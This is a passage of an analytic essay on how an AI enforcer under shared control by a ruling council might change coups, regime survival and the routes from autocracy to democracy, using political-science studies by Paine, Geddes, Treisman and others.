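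A ruler can also arm his allies so that they can defend themselves, but they may use the weapons to attack him. Chad's three main warring parties divided the presidency, the vice-presidency and the defence ministry among themselves in 1979. The defence minister then turned his troops on the government and had won by 1982.

Paine (2024), in *The Threat-Enhancing Effect of Authoritarian Power Sharing*, shows why this danger can stop a ruler from sharing power at all. Suppose the country's income is 100 a year, a civil war would permanently reduce it to 90, and a rival would have a 30% chance of winning. If the ruler refuses to share and the rival rebels, the ruler has a 70% chance of keeping 90, an average of 63. If sharing power would raise the rival's chance of winning to 60%, the rival would have to get at least 54 to stay peaceful. That would leave the ruler at most 46, so he prefers to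 fight for an average of 63.

If the ruler could share the income without strengthening the rival, the rival would settle for 27 and the ruler would keep 73. Both would be at least as well off as in a war, and the country would avoid one. But the rival cannot credibly promise to leave his new strength unused. A council of recent enemies lacks the shared history that helps some regimes get around this problem. Meng and Paine, in *Power Sharing and Authoritarian Stability*, attribute the durability of regimes founded by rebels to leaders who share power with their military commanders, whom they trust after years of fighting on the same side.

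### What an AI enforcer would change

Shared-control AI could let a ruler share power with his allies without giving any of them an army. Each member of the council controlling the AI would have a vote on how it is used, but no troops to attack the others with. If the AI worked as intended, it would stop the ruler from breaking the power-sharing deal and stop his allies from overthrowing him.

In a simple example, a regime has an income of 100 a year, and one faction is thinking of seizing all of it. The attempt succeeds with probability *p*. If it fails, the faction gets nothing from then on.

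On average, trying is worth 100*p* a year, so the faction keeps the peace if its share is at least 100*p*. At *p* = 0.4, it needs at least 40. If the AI refuses to help and *p* falls to 0.05, it needs only 5. This is Paine's condition for peace when fighting destroys nothing. If fighting destroyed a tenth of the income, those minimums would fall to 36 and 4.5.

The numbers are invented, and nobody knows how far shared control would reduce *p*. A faction might still hack the machines, bribe the people who maintain them or find human soldiers. The example also assumes that plotters lose only income if a coup fails, but they may lose their lives. People who fear death would settle for less than 100*p*, with or without the AI.

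The AI could still have a large effect on a coalition of several factions. Suppose five factions have 100 to divide, and whichever strikes first has a 30% chance of success. Each needs at least 30 to keep the peace, or 150 in total, so at least one faction always has a reason to strike. If the AI cuts the chance of success to 5%, the five need only 25 in total, and no faction gains from a coup under any division that gives each at least 5.

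Weaker members may regret this. Suppose each of five factions originally had a 20% chance of winning a coup, so each needed 20 out of 100 and only an equal split would keep the peace. Once the AI has cut that chance to 5%, three members who control the budget can take 30 each and leave 5 for each of the other two, who are much worse off but still have no reason to attempt a coup. A member whose influence came entirely from commanding troops would lose the most.

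Votes would give the losers some protection, because they could offer one of the three a share of 35 to change sides and split most of the rest between themselves. But the two members then left out could do the same, so no majority would be secure for long. The rulers would keep struggling against each other, but with votes instead of troops, unless one majority voted to expel the minority from the council.

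To prevent that, the AI would have to protect each member's seat and share in addition to blocking coups. The council could instruct it not to evict a member, seize his property or enforce a budget that cut his share unless he consented. The AI could check a promise of 20% of oil revenue against the accounts, if the accounts were genuine. A promise of a fair say in foreign policy would be much harder to check. If every change needed the consent of the member who stood to lose by it, the council might be unable to change anything.

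When the faction's price falls from 40 to 5, the other 35 goes to whoever has the bargaining power to claim it. The rulers in the example have no obligation to spend any of it on schools or clinics for citizens. Citizens may still benefit from avoiding a civil war.

### If one leader can reconfigure the machines

The allies' position is far worse if the leader can secretly change whom the AI obeys. Before automation, they had troops and could use them to threaten him. Having given those up, they depend on an AI that he controls. He can cut their share from 40 to nothing, and they cannot punish him.

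The closest human parallel is a peace deal after a civil war. Rebels who hand over their weapons lose their bargaining power, and the government can then break its promises. Researchers cited by Meng and colleagues have therefore studied deals that let rebels keep their arms or join the national army. An ally who dismisses his soldiers because he expects an AI to protect him takes a similar risk.

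Even a small risk that the leader will take control of the AI could be enough to stop an ally from disarming. Suppose an ally with troops can count on 40 a year, and the leader offers him 50 a year to disband them and rely on the AI. Each year there is some chance that the leader gains control of the AI and pays the ally nothing from then on. If the ally values next year's income at 95% of this year's, he should refuse whenever that chance is above about 1.3% a year. Few security engineers would promise that a head of government, with years to try and the resources of a state, has less than a 1.3% chance each year of breaking into a system.

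Control over the machines also takes many forms. The leader might rewrite the software, appoint the technicians who install updates, or decide who counts as a member of the council. Stalin left the Politburo's formal rules largely intact but decided himself who came to its meetings. Similarly, the chair of a council could keep the AI's voting rule but replace the members who vote.

Allies who understood this would demand that any change to the AI require at least as much agreement as an order to use force. They would also want enough notice of proposed changes to respond. Some would want to keep soldiers in reserve, but that would bring back the danger of coups, because the soldiers could attack as well as defend.

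Paine's work suggests looking for powers that help an ally defend his share without helping him overthrow the ruler. One possibility is a switch that lets any member turn the machines off but lets nobody command them alone. If a leader reconfigured the AI, any member could then leave him without an army. The switch would have to work independently of the software he changed, and it would also let any one member shut down the police.

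If the allies are unsure whether the AI is neutral, they may refuse to disarm, which would leave the coalition about as unstable as before. If they wrongly believe it is neutral, shared control could be the leader's easiest route to personal rule. The AI can steady the coalition only if no member can control it and the members have good grounds for believing this.

### Would the rulers still need elections?

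Rulers who trust such an AI might lose one of their own reasons for holding elections. Most theories of democratization assume that the public forces elites to give way. *A Theory of Minimalist Democracy* (Bidner, Francois and Trebbi, 2014) examines why elites would hold elections and respect the results when the public cannot force them to.

The model has a leader, a group of insiders who might stage a coup, and voters whose only power is their vote. The leader can buy off insiders with money and jobs, but he cannot share the prestige of being leader. If money is short, insiders will try to kill him and take his place. An election offers them a chance to lead without the risk of dying in a failed coup, which gives them a reason to wait.

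A leader who loses an election might stay in office. Voters in the model dislike leaders who ignore results, so they would never re-elect him, and he could no longer offer insiders a fair chance of succeeding him. He would have to rule as a tyrant and face repeated coup attempts. A losing leader therefore steps down only if ruling as a tyrant is dangerous enough. Bidner and colleagues prove that he would stay if he could rule securely after ignoring the result.

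Elites could try to take turns without involving voters, for example by tossing a coin. In a later version of the theory, Bidner, Francois and Trebbi (2015) explain why this is less reliable than elections. When a leader refuses to give up his turn, his colleagues have to punish him with a coup, which could get them killed. They would rather accept his offer to forget the matter and go back to taking turns. Since he knows this, he has little reason to leave when his turn ends. Voters make such an offer hard to believe, because his chances at the next election have fallen.

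Shared-control AI would weaken this motive for elections in two ways. It would make coups less likely to succeed, so a leader would have less need to appease insiders and less to fear from ignoring an election defeat. It could also enforce a rota by refusing to recognize a chair whose term had ended. The 2014 version mentions that two branches of Kuwait's ruling family traditionally alternated as emir, and suggests that such arrangements suit small, close-knit elites. If an AI enforced the rota, council members who distrusted each other could also take turns in power.

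If each member of the elite has a 5% chance each year of dying from causes other than a coup, the formula in the 2014 version of the model rules out elections that elites respect of their own accord when a coup has less than about a 5.5% chance of success. The 5% chance of success in the bargaining example is just below that threshold. At 40%, such elections are possible if the leader has little patronage to hand out and incumbents usually win. The exact threshold means little, since a yearly death rate of 3% would lower it to about 3.2%, but security against coups clearly works against elections in this model.

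The elections Bidner and colleagues describe take place in countries where parties really compete for office, but the press is not free, the courts are weak, and the move away from autocracy brings the public few material benefits. Yet they find that competitive elections are usually the first democratic feature to appear when a country leaves autocracy, before limits on the executive or broad political participation. Countries can stay at that stage for a long time, but a council that doesn't need elections may never reach it.

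An AI that can enforce a rota could also enforce an election result. It could stop obeying a president who had lost, which would help a country whose rulers had other reasons to let people vote. Some of those reasons would remain after automation. A faction may want the support of people outside the regime, and Magaloni points out that after the Cold War many autocrats adopted elections to get money from foreign donors, which a council safe from coups might still need.

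## Evidence that united elites make regimes last

Shared-control AI would entrench a closed oligarchy only if rulers who are safe from each other stay in power longer. Nobody can test this with AI yet, but political scientists have measured how long autocracies with human soldiers last. Some kinds last several times longer than others, but it is harder to show that unity among the rulers is the reason.

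### How long autocracies last

Geddes, Wright and Frantz (2014), in *Autocratic Breakdown and Regime Transitions*, identified 280 autocratic regimes between 1946 and 2010 in countries with more than a million people. They define a regime by its rules, including informal ones about which group its leaders come from. They therefore count two regimes in Iran since 1925, the shahs' monarchy and the clerics' theocracy, with no democracy in between. A regime fails when an opponent wins a competitive election and takes office, when a coup, revolt or invasion brings in a government with different rules, or when the rulers themselves change who may govern.

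Most of the regimes fall into four types, depending on whether a ruling party, a royal family, the officer corps or one person controls policy, the choice of leaders and the security forces. The military type covers only juntas whose leader has to consult other officers. Idi Amin was a general, but his government in Uganda counts as personal rule because he shut most of the army out of decisions. Closed oligarchies can fall under the party, royal or military type.

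Military regimes failed in about 13% of years and monarchies in about 2%. If the risk is the same every year, half of military regimes fail within about five years and half of monarchies within about 34. The formula for this median lifetime in years is ln 0.5 / ln(1 − *f*), where *f* is the yearly chance of failure.

The constant risk of failure is a simplification, but it fits the data as a whole quite well. In 2010, 54 of the 280 regimes were still in power, so about 226 had failed in 4,587 years of rule. That is a failure rate of 4.9% a year, which implies a median life of just under 14 years, close to the median of 14 that Geddes and colleagues observed.

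The observed lifetimes of personal rule and party regimes give a rough idea of their yearly risk of failure. Military regimes and personal rule together had a median life of eight years, which corresponds to a failure rate of about 8% a year. Juntas failed faster than that, so personal rule must have failed somewhat more slowly. Party regimes and monarchies lasted about as long as whole unbroken stretches of autocracy, which had a median length of 23 years in a comparison dataset. That corresponds to a failure rate of about 3% a year.

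| Type of regime | Chance of failing in a year | Median life |
|---|---|---|
| All autocracies | 4.9% (calculated) | 14 years |
| Military | 13% | 5 years (calculated) |
| Monarchy | 2% | 34 years (calculated) |
| Military and personal rule together | 8% (calculated) | 8 years |
| Party and monarchy together | 3% (calculated) | roughly 23 years |

The figure for monarchies rests on only 19 cases, 12 of which collapsed.

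Sharing power within a group is evidently not enough to keep a regime going. Party regimes and royal families share power and clearly outlast one-person rule, but juntas also share power and fail fastest.

### What holds the long-lived regimes together

The political scientists Steven Levitsky and Lucan Way think a ruling party's unity in a crisis depends on its origins. Jobs and money keep a party together in good years, but in a crisis, members who expect it to lose may leave early. Parties that came to power through a revolution or a liberation war hold together better, because their members share an identity, accept discipline and regard defectors as traitors.

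Meng and Paine tested a similar idea on African regimes from 1960 to 2017. Regimes founded by rebels broke down less often than other autocracies and faced fewer coups. More than three-quarters of the 21 rebel regimes in the data were still in power when Meng and Paine wrote. These regimes were also more likely to have a defence minister, usually a high-ranking former rebel, whereas other rulers often left the post empty or took it themselves.

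One explanation for the stability of Africa's rebel regimes is trust between old comrades. Another is that the victorious rebels had replaced the state's army with their own, leaving no rival force to stage a coup. Shared-control AI could also replace the army, but it could not give five suspicious council members a shared past. If trust was the main reason these regimes lasted, shared-control AI would add less stability than their record suggests.

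A party might also help a regime last without any history of war. Geddes, Frantz and Wright (2014) report in *Military Rule* that, among military leaders who seized power, those who later created a party had regimes that lasted three times as long on average as those without a civilian party. But the leaders who managed to build a party may have been in a stronger position to begin with. Jason Brownlee, like Magaloni and Boix and Svolik, credits ruling parties with helping a coalition's members cooperate.

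In *Accessing the State*, Meng doubts that parties by themselves make regimes last. Almost half of the ruling parties in dominant-party regimes between 1946 and 2008 did not outlive the death or departure of their founding leader. Mobutu Sese Seko declared Zaire, now the Democratic Republic of Congo, a one-party state, but his party served only to glorify him, and he purged its leading members at will.

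Meng argues that an institution constrains a ruler only if it gives somebody else real power. A vice-president or defence minister controls money and staff, can build a following, and becomes an obvious person to rally around if the ruler breaks his promises. A council member with a vote over the state's machines would have some real power, certainly more than a seat in Mobutu's party gave, but could only block the leader, not replace him. Meng's evidence therefore supports shared control less directly than it might seem, because the constraints she describes work by making an overthrow easier, while shared-control AI is supposed to make one nearly impossible.

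### Why juntas share power and still fall

Juntas are surprisingly short-lived, given that they have guns, a chain of command and discipline. Geddes and colleagues attribute this partly to how soldiers' loyalty works. Any officer who controls a few hundred troops could oust the leader. Junta members can promise each other not to do so, but that promise means little if their own subordinates might act without them. The promise holds in a united army because subordinates obey, but in an army with ethnic or personal factions, nobody can make it on everyone's behalf.

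Officers can also give up power and return to the barracks with their careers intact, and they often care more about keeping the army united than about governing. A personal ruler's associates rarely have such a fallback, so they cling to power. Between 1946 and 2010, insurgents, uprisings, invasions or other forms of coercion ended only about 43% of military regimes, compared with more than 90% of personalist ones.

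Barbara Geddes earlier compared bargaining between military factions to a game in which two players disagree about what to do but would both rather do the same thing than go separate ways. Suppose, for illustration, that the hardliners in a junta value governing together at 10 and returning to the barracks together at 6. If the army splits, everybody gets 0, because officers may shoot at each other. Once the other faction announces that it is returning to the barracks, the hardliners follow, since 6 is better than 0.

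Suppose instead that the force consists of machines that keep obeying whoever remains on the council. A resignation would no longer split the army. The hardliners might then value governing alone at 8, and they would stay. This depends on the voting rule. If the machines act only with the consent of every original member, a faction that walks out can still deprive the government of its force.

Shared-control AI would remove another of the junta's weaknesses, its reliance on soldiers who may refuse to fire on civilians. Military rulers tend to leave repression to special security services, partly because they fear such refusals from ordinary soldiers. Several African armies first intervened in politics when their officers overthrew a civilian dictator who had ordered the army to suppress demonstrations.

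The poor record of juntas is therefore weak evidence that a council with shared-control AI would fall quickly, though some weaknesses of military rule would remain. Officers have little training in running a modern economy or bargaining with interest groups, and a junta without a party has few civilian supporters. Machines would not fix bad economic policy, though they might help a government survive the anger it causes.

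### Does unity cause survival?

Cohesion and survival are hard to separate, partly because of how regime failure is defined. If a coup replaces a military leader with someone from his inner circle, Geddes and colleagues count it as a change of leader. They count it as a regime failure if the whole leadership group changes too, for instance because officers from another ethnic group take over. This is sensible, but it means a ruling group that stays together through a coup has survived almost by definition.

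Bolivia shows how much this choice matters. Current or former military officers governed the country from 1964 to 1979, so a dataset that classified regimes only by the leader's background would show one long military government. Geddes and colleagues instead identify three regimes: an alliance of soldiers and civilians under General Barrientos, a junta from 1969 to 1971, and then the personal rule of Hugo Banzer. Their coding treats the junta's two years as evidence that collective military rule is short-lived, and it doesn't record how much longer officers stayed in power.

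Hadenius and Teorell (2006), in *Authoritarian Regimes*, object to an earlier version of the classification for a related reason. It counted the absence of any change of government as one sign of a party regime, so a regime could earn the label partly by staying in power, which would make party regimes look durable. They prefer to treat personal rule as something any regime can have to a greater or lesser degree. But they measure it by how often the head of government changes, so a leader who lasts a long time looks more like a personal ruler, however much power his colleagues have over him.

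Researchers can rarely observe unity directly. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz (2022), in *After Putin*, compared leaders who had governed for at least twenty years and concluded that agreement among elites about repression was the key factor where leaders died in office. In some cases they inferred that agreement from the absence of visible discontent, though people in a harsh dictatorship have good reason to hide their discontent.

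One of their examples is Lansana Conté, who ruled Guinea for 24 years. His forces fired on protesters in 2007, killing at least 30 people, and he stayed in power until he died of natural causes in December 2008. Officers seized power within hours. The elite may really have been united in 2007, but some of those who kept quiet were probably waiting for him to die.

Burkina Faso offers somewhat better evidence, because the splits were visible well before the regime fell. Zéphirin Diabré, a former regime stalwart, left the ruling party in 2010 and founded an opposition party that won 19 seats in 2012. Part of the army mutinied in 2011, and President Blaise Compaoré resigned amid mass protests in 2014. Even here, the regime's weakness could have caused the splits, since ambitious politicians tend to leave governments that already look weak.

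A regime's strength probably often produces elite unity as well as resulting from it, because officials stay loyal to a government they expect to last. Magaloni's theory of the ruling party depends on this effect. An economic boom or a weak opposition could also make a regime both more united and more durable, even if unity did nothing to help it last.

Meng and Paine's study deals with part of the problem, because we can tell whether a regime began in rebellion before we know how long it will last. But rebels who win a war have also defeated their most dangerous opponents, and that could explain their long rule even if comradeship played no part.

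The research makes it plausible that a united ruling group lasts longer, but it is much less certain how much longer a given group would last if something made it more united. Shared-control AI would be that kind of intervention. It could stop rulers who distrust each other from acting on their distrust without making them loyal to each other.

### When a leader dies

The death of a leader is a useful test because politics usually doesn't decide when it happens. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz (2016), in *When Dictators Die*, found that it rarely leads to change. Good Authority's *What happens when ailing dictators die?* gives figures for all 79 autocrats who died of natural causes in office between 1946 and 2012. Their regimes were still intact in 87% of cases after one year and 76% after five. When leaders left in other ways, such as coups, revolts or term limits, only 43% of regimes survived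 the following year.

Uzbekistan's Islam Karimov died in September 2016 after ruling since independence in 1991. Under the constitution, the chairman of the Senate should have taken over, but the elite chose the prime minister instead, and the regime carried on. The people around a dictator have usually decided to support the system long before he dies, and a public quarrel would put their privileges at risk.

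Leaders who die in office are unrepresentative, though. They had ruled for 16 years on average, compared with seven for other leaders, and a regime that could protect its leader until he died of old age was probably already secure.

When the leader died, 22% of highly personalized dictatorships collapsed, compared with 6% of those with stronger institutions, where a party, a politically active army or a royal family can settle who comes next. These percentages are based on few collapses, however. Across all 79 cases, 13% of regimes, or about ten, collapsed in the first year.

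Guinea had a ruling party, a legislature and regular elections when Ahmed Sékou Touré died in 1984. Soldiers led by Lansana Conté seized power before Touré's associates had settled the succession, and abolished all three. Tanzania's ruling party stayed in office after its founding president, Julius Nyerere, stepped down in 1985.

Under personal rule, the overthrow of a leader, unlike a natural death, usually ends the regime too, since the yearly chances of overthrow and regime failure are about the same. Monarchs lost power in about 5% of years, but monarchies failed in only 2%. Juntas removed their leaders most often, in 16 to 20% of years, and sometimes continued under another officer.

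Many rulers refuse to name an heir because the heir might try to take power early, but this refusal makes succession riskier. Kazakhstan's Nursultan Nazarbayev gave the presidency to Kassym-Jomart Tokayev in 2019 and kept real power as chairman of the Security Council. During the protests of January 2022, Tokayev forced him out of that post and arrested the intelligence chief, who was close to Nazarbayev.

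Shared-control AI could make an heir less dangerous to the current leader, because the heir couldn't use it against the leader without the council's approval. If rulers then named successors earlier, succession would no longer be one of the few times when their regimes are predictably weak.

A council also doesn't lose its whole leadership when one member dies. In a council of five, the remaining four can choose a replacement, and a council that keeps doing this has no natural lifespan. A vacancy could still cause a deadlock. If the council is divided three to two and one of the three dies, the two sides are tied, and neither can appoint the replacement alone.

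### A third of the harm, for more than three times as long

Citizens might prefer a milder government that lasts to a harsher one that soon falls, depending on how much milder it is and how much longer it lasts. Suppose one-person rule does three units of harm a year and rule by a closed group does one. The group does more harm in total if it stays in power more than three times as long.

If personal rule does three units of harm a year and fails in 7% of years, slightly below the pooled figure for juntas and personal rulers, it lasts about 14 years on average (1 divided by 0.07) and does 43 units of harm. A group that does one unit a year and fails in 3% of years, like party regimes and monarchies combined, lasts 33 years on average and does 33 units. At the 2% rate for monarchies alone, it lasts 50 years and does 50 units. These averages exceed the medians because a few regimes last a very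 long time. At this harm ratio, the record of human regimes doesn't settle which kind of rule does more total harm, since the group does less than the personal ruler at the 3% rate and more at the 2% rate.

But this calculation assumes that the harm stops when the regime fails, and more than half of the failures that Geddes and colleagues recorded led to another autocracy. A short reign doesn't help citizens if another dictator follows. Suppose each regime gives way to another of the same kind until a failure leads to democracy. If *f* is the yearly chance of failure and *q* is the chance that a failure leads to democracy, the average wait for democracy is 1/(*f* × *q*) years.

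If personal rule has a 7% annual failure rate and a one in four chance of democracy after each failure, the average wait for democracy is 57 years and the total harm is 171 units. For a closed group with a 2% failure rate and an even chance of democracy, the wait is 100 years and the harm is 100 units. The group is better for citizens in this example, even though each of its regimes lasts three and a half times as long. If *q*, the chance of democracy after a failure, were the same for both, the group would be slightly worse.

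Nobody knows the real harm ratio. Research that Geddes and colleagues review finds that party regimes torture, kill and imprison people less than other autocracies, while juntas do so about as much as the others. Juntas restrict civil liberties less than personal rulers. Officers who rule alone start more wars than juntas, which start more than party regimes. None of these findings shows that a closed group does a third of the harm, and there is no agreed way to combine censorship and disappearances into one measure of harm. A single famine or mass killing could also outweigh decades of ordinary repression.

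The lifetimes are just as uncertain, because machines could lengthen both kinds of rule. A dictator whose army obeyed only him would have little to fear from colleagues or crowds, and might rule until he died. If leaders' deaths were the only remaining threat, and were equally frequent under both systems, the collapse rates of 22% and 6% would make group rule last about 3.7 times as long. That is more than three, but the estimate is based on about ten collapses, all in regimes that still needed human soldiers.

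The harm a regime does also changes over its lifetime. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz found that repression rose towards the end of long tenures and tended to ease in the five years after the leader left, especially when a personal ruler had governed for twenty years or more. A council that replaces its members one at a time might avoid that rise, but its citizens might also never get the easing that tends to follow a leader's departure.

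## How splits among rulers have led to democracy, and how often

A ruling council that never splits should worry citizens most if splits are the usual way out of autocracy. In 1986 the political scientists Guillermo O'Donnell and Philippe Schmitter argued that every transition from authoritarian rule begins, directly or indirectly, with important divisions inside the regime. If they were right, an AI that keeps rulers united also prevents a transition to democracy.

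Geddes (2004) found in *Authoritarian Breakdown* that the claim that transitions to democracy start with a split in the regime fits military regimes much better than others. O'Donnell and Schmitter drew on cases from Latin America and southern Europe, where military officers had often governed. Most of the transitions that followed the Soviet collapse did not start with a split in the old regime, nor did most of those in Africa, where the pressure usually came from the public.

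Geddes attributes the difference to what a losing faction can fall back on. Party officials can't return to the barracks as military officers can. A faction that loses an argument inside a ruling party still benefits from the party's policies and connections, so most officials avoid taking sides until they see who wins. They desert only when they expect the party to lose power anyway.

Under personal rule, the leader pays a rival faction just enough that plotting against him isn't worth the risk. The arrangement breaks down when he is too ill to detect plots or when an economic crisis leaves him unable to pay.

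If no single faction could control the AI, a faction that left a junta would take no troops with it. Such AI would therefore change military regimes the most, and those are the regimes where splits have done the most to bring about democracy.

Mainwaring (1989), in *Transitions to Democracy and Democratic Consolidation*, agrees that some division is necessary, and finds it hard to imagine a regime changing while its members are united and want to stay in power. But the division need not be about democracy. Ministers who all want to keep the public out of government may disagree over foreign trade, and their dispute can still give the opposition room to organize. Mainwaring's example is Argentina between 1969 and 1973, where General Alejandro Lanusse ended up accepting almost everything he had hoped to prevent.

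### From a quarrel to an election

Researchers use "softliners" for regime insiders who are willing to relax repression and talk to opponents, and "hardliners" for those who are unwilling. Softliners are rarely convinced democrats. O'Donnell and Schmitter (quoted in Biekart 2015) say that the two groups may start out equally ready to use force. Some insiders become softliners when they realize that the regime will soon need some kind of election to justify its rule.

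When rulers split, some may bargain with moderate opponents. In 1989 Poland's Communists brought Solidarity, the trade union that led the opposition, into politics, hoping it would support painful price rises. They let it compete in an election and lost badly. One senior official said nobody had predicted such a heavy defeat.

A faction can also extend the vote to win allies. Llavador and Oxoby (2005) developed this idea into a theory of competition between elite parties. Suppose the party in government expects only 45 of 100 votes. If it gives the vote to 50 more people and 35 of them support it, it wins 80 to 70. Britain's Liberals made a similar calculation in 1884, when William Gladstone's government gave the vote to rural householders. His colleague Joseph Chamberlain expected the new voters to give the party a majority.

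Sometimes the faction that wants change is rich but politically weak. Ansell and Samuels (2014) argue that people with property may favour democracy because they fear what an unchecked ruler could take from them. They need allies against the ruler, much as Gladstone's party needed voters' support against its rivals.

Groups that have fought for years without a winner may settle on elections as a compromise. Colombia's Liberals and Conservatives did so in agreements between 1956 and 1958, after years of bloodshed between their supporters and a period of military rule. They agreed to take turns in the presidency and divide government posts equally. The pact restored elections but fixed much of their outcome in advance.

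Finally, enforcers may turn on the ruler. In Guatemala's 1944 congressional election, government candidates were credited with about 4,000 more votes than people had cast. Disgusted officers overthrew the dictatorship, and a more democratic government followed.

Shared-control AI would affect these routes differently. Guatemala's officers needed troops, which a council member would no longer have. Britain's Liberals needed only a majority in Parliament, and a majority on a council could also vote to let more people choose its members, but it would do so only if it needed their support. If three members of five already control the machines and don't expect to lose control, they gain little from giving millions of people a vote. Compromise after a long struggle also becomes less likely if the AI prevents the struggle, because a peaceful deadlock harms the rulers much less than a civil war.

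### Treisman's study of 270 democratizations

The political scientist Daniel Treisman tried to establish how often rulers bring about democracy by choice and how often by mistake. For *Democracy by mistake* (Treisman, 2020), he collected 316 episodes since 1800 that existing datasets counted as democratization. He dropped 46, mostly because he could find no real democratic reform behind them, and studied the other 270.

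Scholars disagree about what counts as democratization, so Treisman used eight definitions. Two count any large move towards democracy within three years, wherever the country ends up. One of these requires a rise of six points on the 21-point Polity scale, and the other a rise of 0.3 on an index from 0 to 1. Three more require a country to cross a threshold, such as holding free and competitive elections in which at least half of all men can vote. The last three require both making a large move and crossing a threshold. Depending on the definition, between 51 and 183 episodes qualify.

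Treisman drew on more than 2,000 sources, including histories, newspapers, diaries, memoirs and diplomatic cables, to write a synopsis of each episode. He then rated how well the evidence fitted each explanation on a five-point scale from "very probably no" to "very probably yes", and counted an explanation only if it received one of the top two ratings.

By his definition, a ruler makes a mistake if another feasible choice had a higher expected payoff, given the true odds. This includes sensible decisions based on bad information. It excludes gambles that were worth taking but failed, and decisions to open the political system to avoid bloodshed or because the ruler expected to win free elections.

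Rulers' mistakes contributed to an average of 74% of democratizations across the eight definitions (range 67 to 85%). In another 23%, the rulers chose democracy without any clear mistake, and in 3% they lost power without having made one. Two-thirds of the rulers who made mistakes made at least two kinds.

Elite splits appear in several of Treisman's categories. Rulers needlessly alienated the army or security services in 19 to 30% of cases, and split their civilian supporters in 12 to 22%. A compromise between deadlocked groups fits 12 to 24% of cases. Only 3 to 8% fit the theory that a faction extends the vote to beat its rivals, and most of those are old. In Treisman's online appendix, the share fitting this theory averages 13% for the first wave of democratization, which ended in 1926, but only 2% for the third and most recent wave.

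These figures probably understate how often splits mattered, because Treisman counts a split as a mistake only if the ruler could have avoided it. Unavoidable splits would not appear in those two categories.

Treisman's coding held up in some checks. A research assistant who had not seen his results coded 14 randomly chosen episodes from the same sources and agreed with him on the 12 he had attributed to mistakes. The share attributed to mistakes was 81% among the best-documented episodes and 77% among democracies that lasted.

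Hindsight bias is harder to rule out. Anyone reading about a fallen ruler, including the assistant, knows that his plan failed, which makes it easier to see a better one. Treisman rejected about 7% of possible mistakes because the better choice would have required changing too much earlier history, but it is still a matter of judgement whether the remaining alternatives would have worked.

### What a study of successes cannot show

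Treisman studied only cases where democratization happened, so his shares do not show how likely a split is to produce it. The average share for splits in the civilian elite is 15%, which would be about 40 of the 270 episodes, but the study does not give the total number of such splits in all autocracies since 1800. If there were 80, half led to democracy, and if there were 800, only 5% did.

It also cannot show that mistakes make democratization more likely, because autocrats who stayed in power may have blundered just as often. For this reason, Treisman makes no general causal claim. He suggests that a mistake can trigger democratization in a country where wealth, education or other conditions already make it possible, while the same mistake elsewhere merely replaces one autocrat with another.

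The study is still useful for thinking about shared-control AI because it describes how past transitions happened. If a transition depended on officers turning their troops on the ruler, it could not have happened that way with an army of machines, though the country might have become democratic by other means.

### Which mistakes would the AI make harmless?

The table combines Treisman's shares with a judgement about each mistake. These judgements are based on reasoning rather than findings, and they assume the AI works as intended and has replaced most soldiers and police. "Closes" means the mistake could hardly bring down the regime any more, and "narrows" means it would do so less often.

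| Rulers' mistake | Average share of democratizations (range) | Effect of shared-control AI |
|---|---|---|
| Alienating the army or security services | 26% (19–30%) | Closes |
| Using repression that provokes more opposition | 22% (16–29%) | Narrows |
| Mishandling an election or referendum | 22% (19–27%) | Leaves open |
| Failing badly in domestic policy | 18% (15–23%) | Leaves open |
| Failing badly in foreign policy | 17% (14–25%) | Leaves open |
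| Splitting the civilian elite | 15% (12–22%) | Narrows |
| Refusing a timely concession | 13% (9–15%) | Narrows |
| Using too little repression or surveillance | 12% (10–15%) | Narrows |
| Making concessions that strengthen the opposition | 10% (8–12%) | Narrows |
| Choosing a secret reformer or a weak leader | 8% (7–12%) | Narrows |

The clearest case is a ruler who alienates the army. General Alfredo Stroessner of Paraguay angered fellow officers by grooming his son to succeed him. He then reassigned those he distrusted but left them in command of troops, and they overthrew him in 1989. If AI under shared control had replaced the soldiers, these officers would have had no troops to use against him.

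A ruler's civilian allies can weaken him without using troops. In 2002, Kenya's President Daniel arap Moi passed over the leading figures in his party and backed the untested Uhuru Kenyatta as his successor. They defected, and the opposition won the election. An AI under shared control would have made no difference unless the government had used it to stop the vote. In Argentina, Juan Perón's quarrel with the Catholic Church united his enemies in 1955, and the armed forces removed him, which shared control of the AI could have prevented.

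Rulers with AI would still misjudge how much force to use. In Bangladesh in 1990, the shooting of several students and a professor set off nationwide demonstrations that ended in the president's arrest. Machines might contain such a backlash better than soldiers, who can desert, but they would not stop foreign governments from reacting or make the public forget the killings. Automated surveillance could also make up for rulers who miss a plot or go on holiday while unrest spreads.

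Rulers have also lost power after mistiming concessions. King Louis-Philippe of France refused to add even 50,000 voters to the rolls because he feared losing his majority, and he lost his throne in the revolution of 1848. Sudan's General Ibrahim Abboud allowed free debates in 1964 so that students could vent their frustration, and he lost power within weeks. A council protected by machines would have more time to correct either kind of error.

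Most of these effects come from automation, so a dictator with sole control of the machines would get them too. Sharing control matters more when the leader turns out to be a reformer. Francisco Franco chose Juan Carlos as his successor and allowed Adolfo Suárez to rise, and the two men dismantled his regime after his death. If a dictatorship gave one person command of all its machines, a secret democrat who inherited that post could democratize the country even if every colleague objected, whereas a reformer on a council would have to persuade a majority.

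But shared control would also protect a reforming majority from hardliners. Mainwaring notes that hardliners often threaten a coup during a transition. In Spain in 1981, plotters seized the parliament, expecting most officers to go along. According to Geddes, most officers probably would have if King Juan Carlos had not telephoned senior commanders to say that he opposed the coup. One conspirator concluded that next time they should cut the king's phone line. With an AI that ignored any order without a valid vote, the outcome would have depended less on a few telephone calls.

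Rulers with such an AI could still make mistakes that don't depend on who commands the police. Jean-Claude Duvalier of Haiti could still have provoked riots by televising his wife's lavish ball to a hungry country. Rulers could also still call elections and lose them, unless they became so secure that they stopped holding them. Nicaragua's Sandinistas lost an election they had called in 1990, and Augusto Pinochet lost his 1988 plebiscite in Chile.

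Wars would also remain dangerous for rulers. Argentina's General Leopoldo Galtieri invaded the Falkland Islands in 1982 because he was sure that Britain would not fight, and defeat discredited military rule. Treisman suggests that collective leaderships may vet such decisions better than personal rulers do, but they can still misjudge them, as Galtieri's junta did.

The shares in the table cannot be added up to estimate how many democratizations the AI would have prevented. They total 163% because most rulers who made mistakes made several kinds, with an average of about 2.2 kinds in each episode that had any. A ruler like Stroessner whose army could not turn against him might still have lost a war or an election. Keeping armies from turning on rulers could have affected at most the roughly 26% of past democratizations in which this played a part, and many of those had other causes as well.

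### Splits that lead to another autocracy

A split can bring down a regime without leading to democracy. In *Reflections on 'Transitology'*, Schmitter writes that a return to autocracy had historically been the most likely result of a transition. He was surprised that none of the countries he and O'Donnell first studied had suddenly returned to it.

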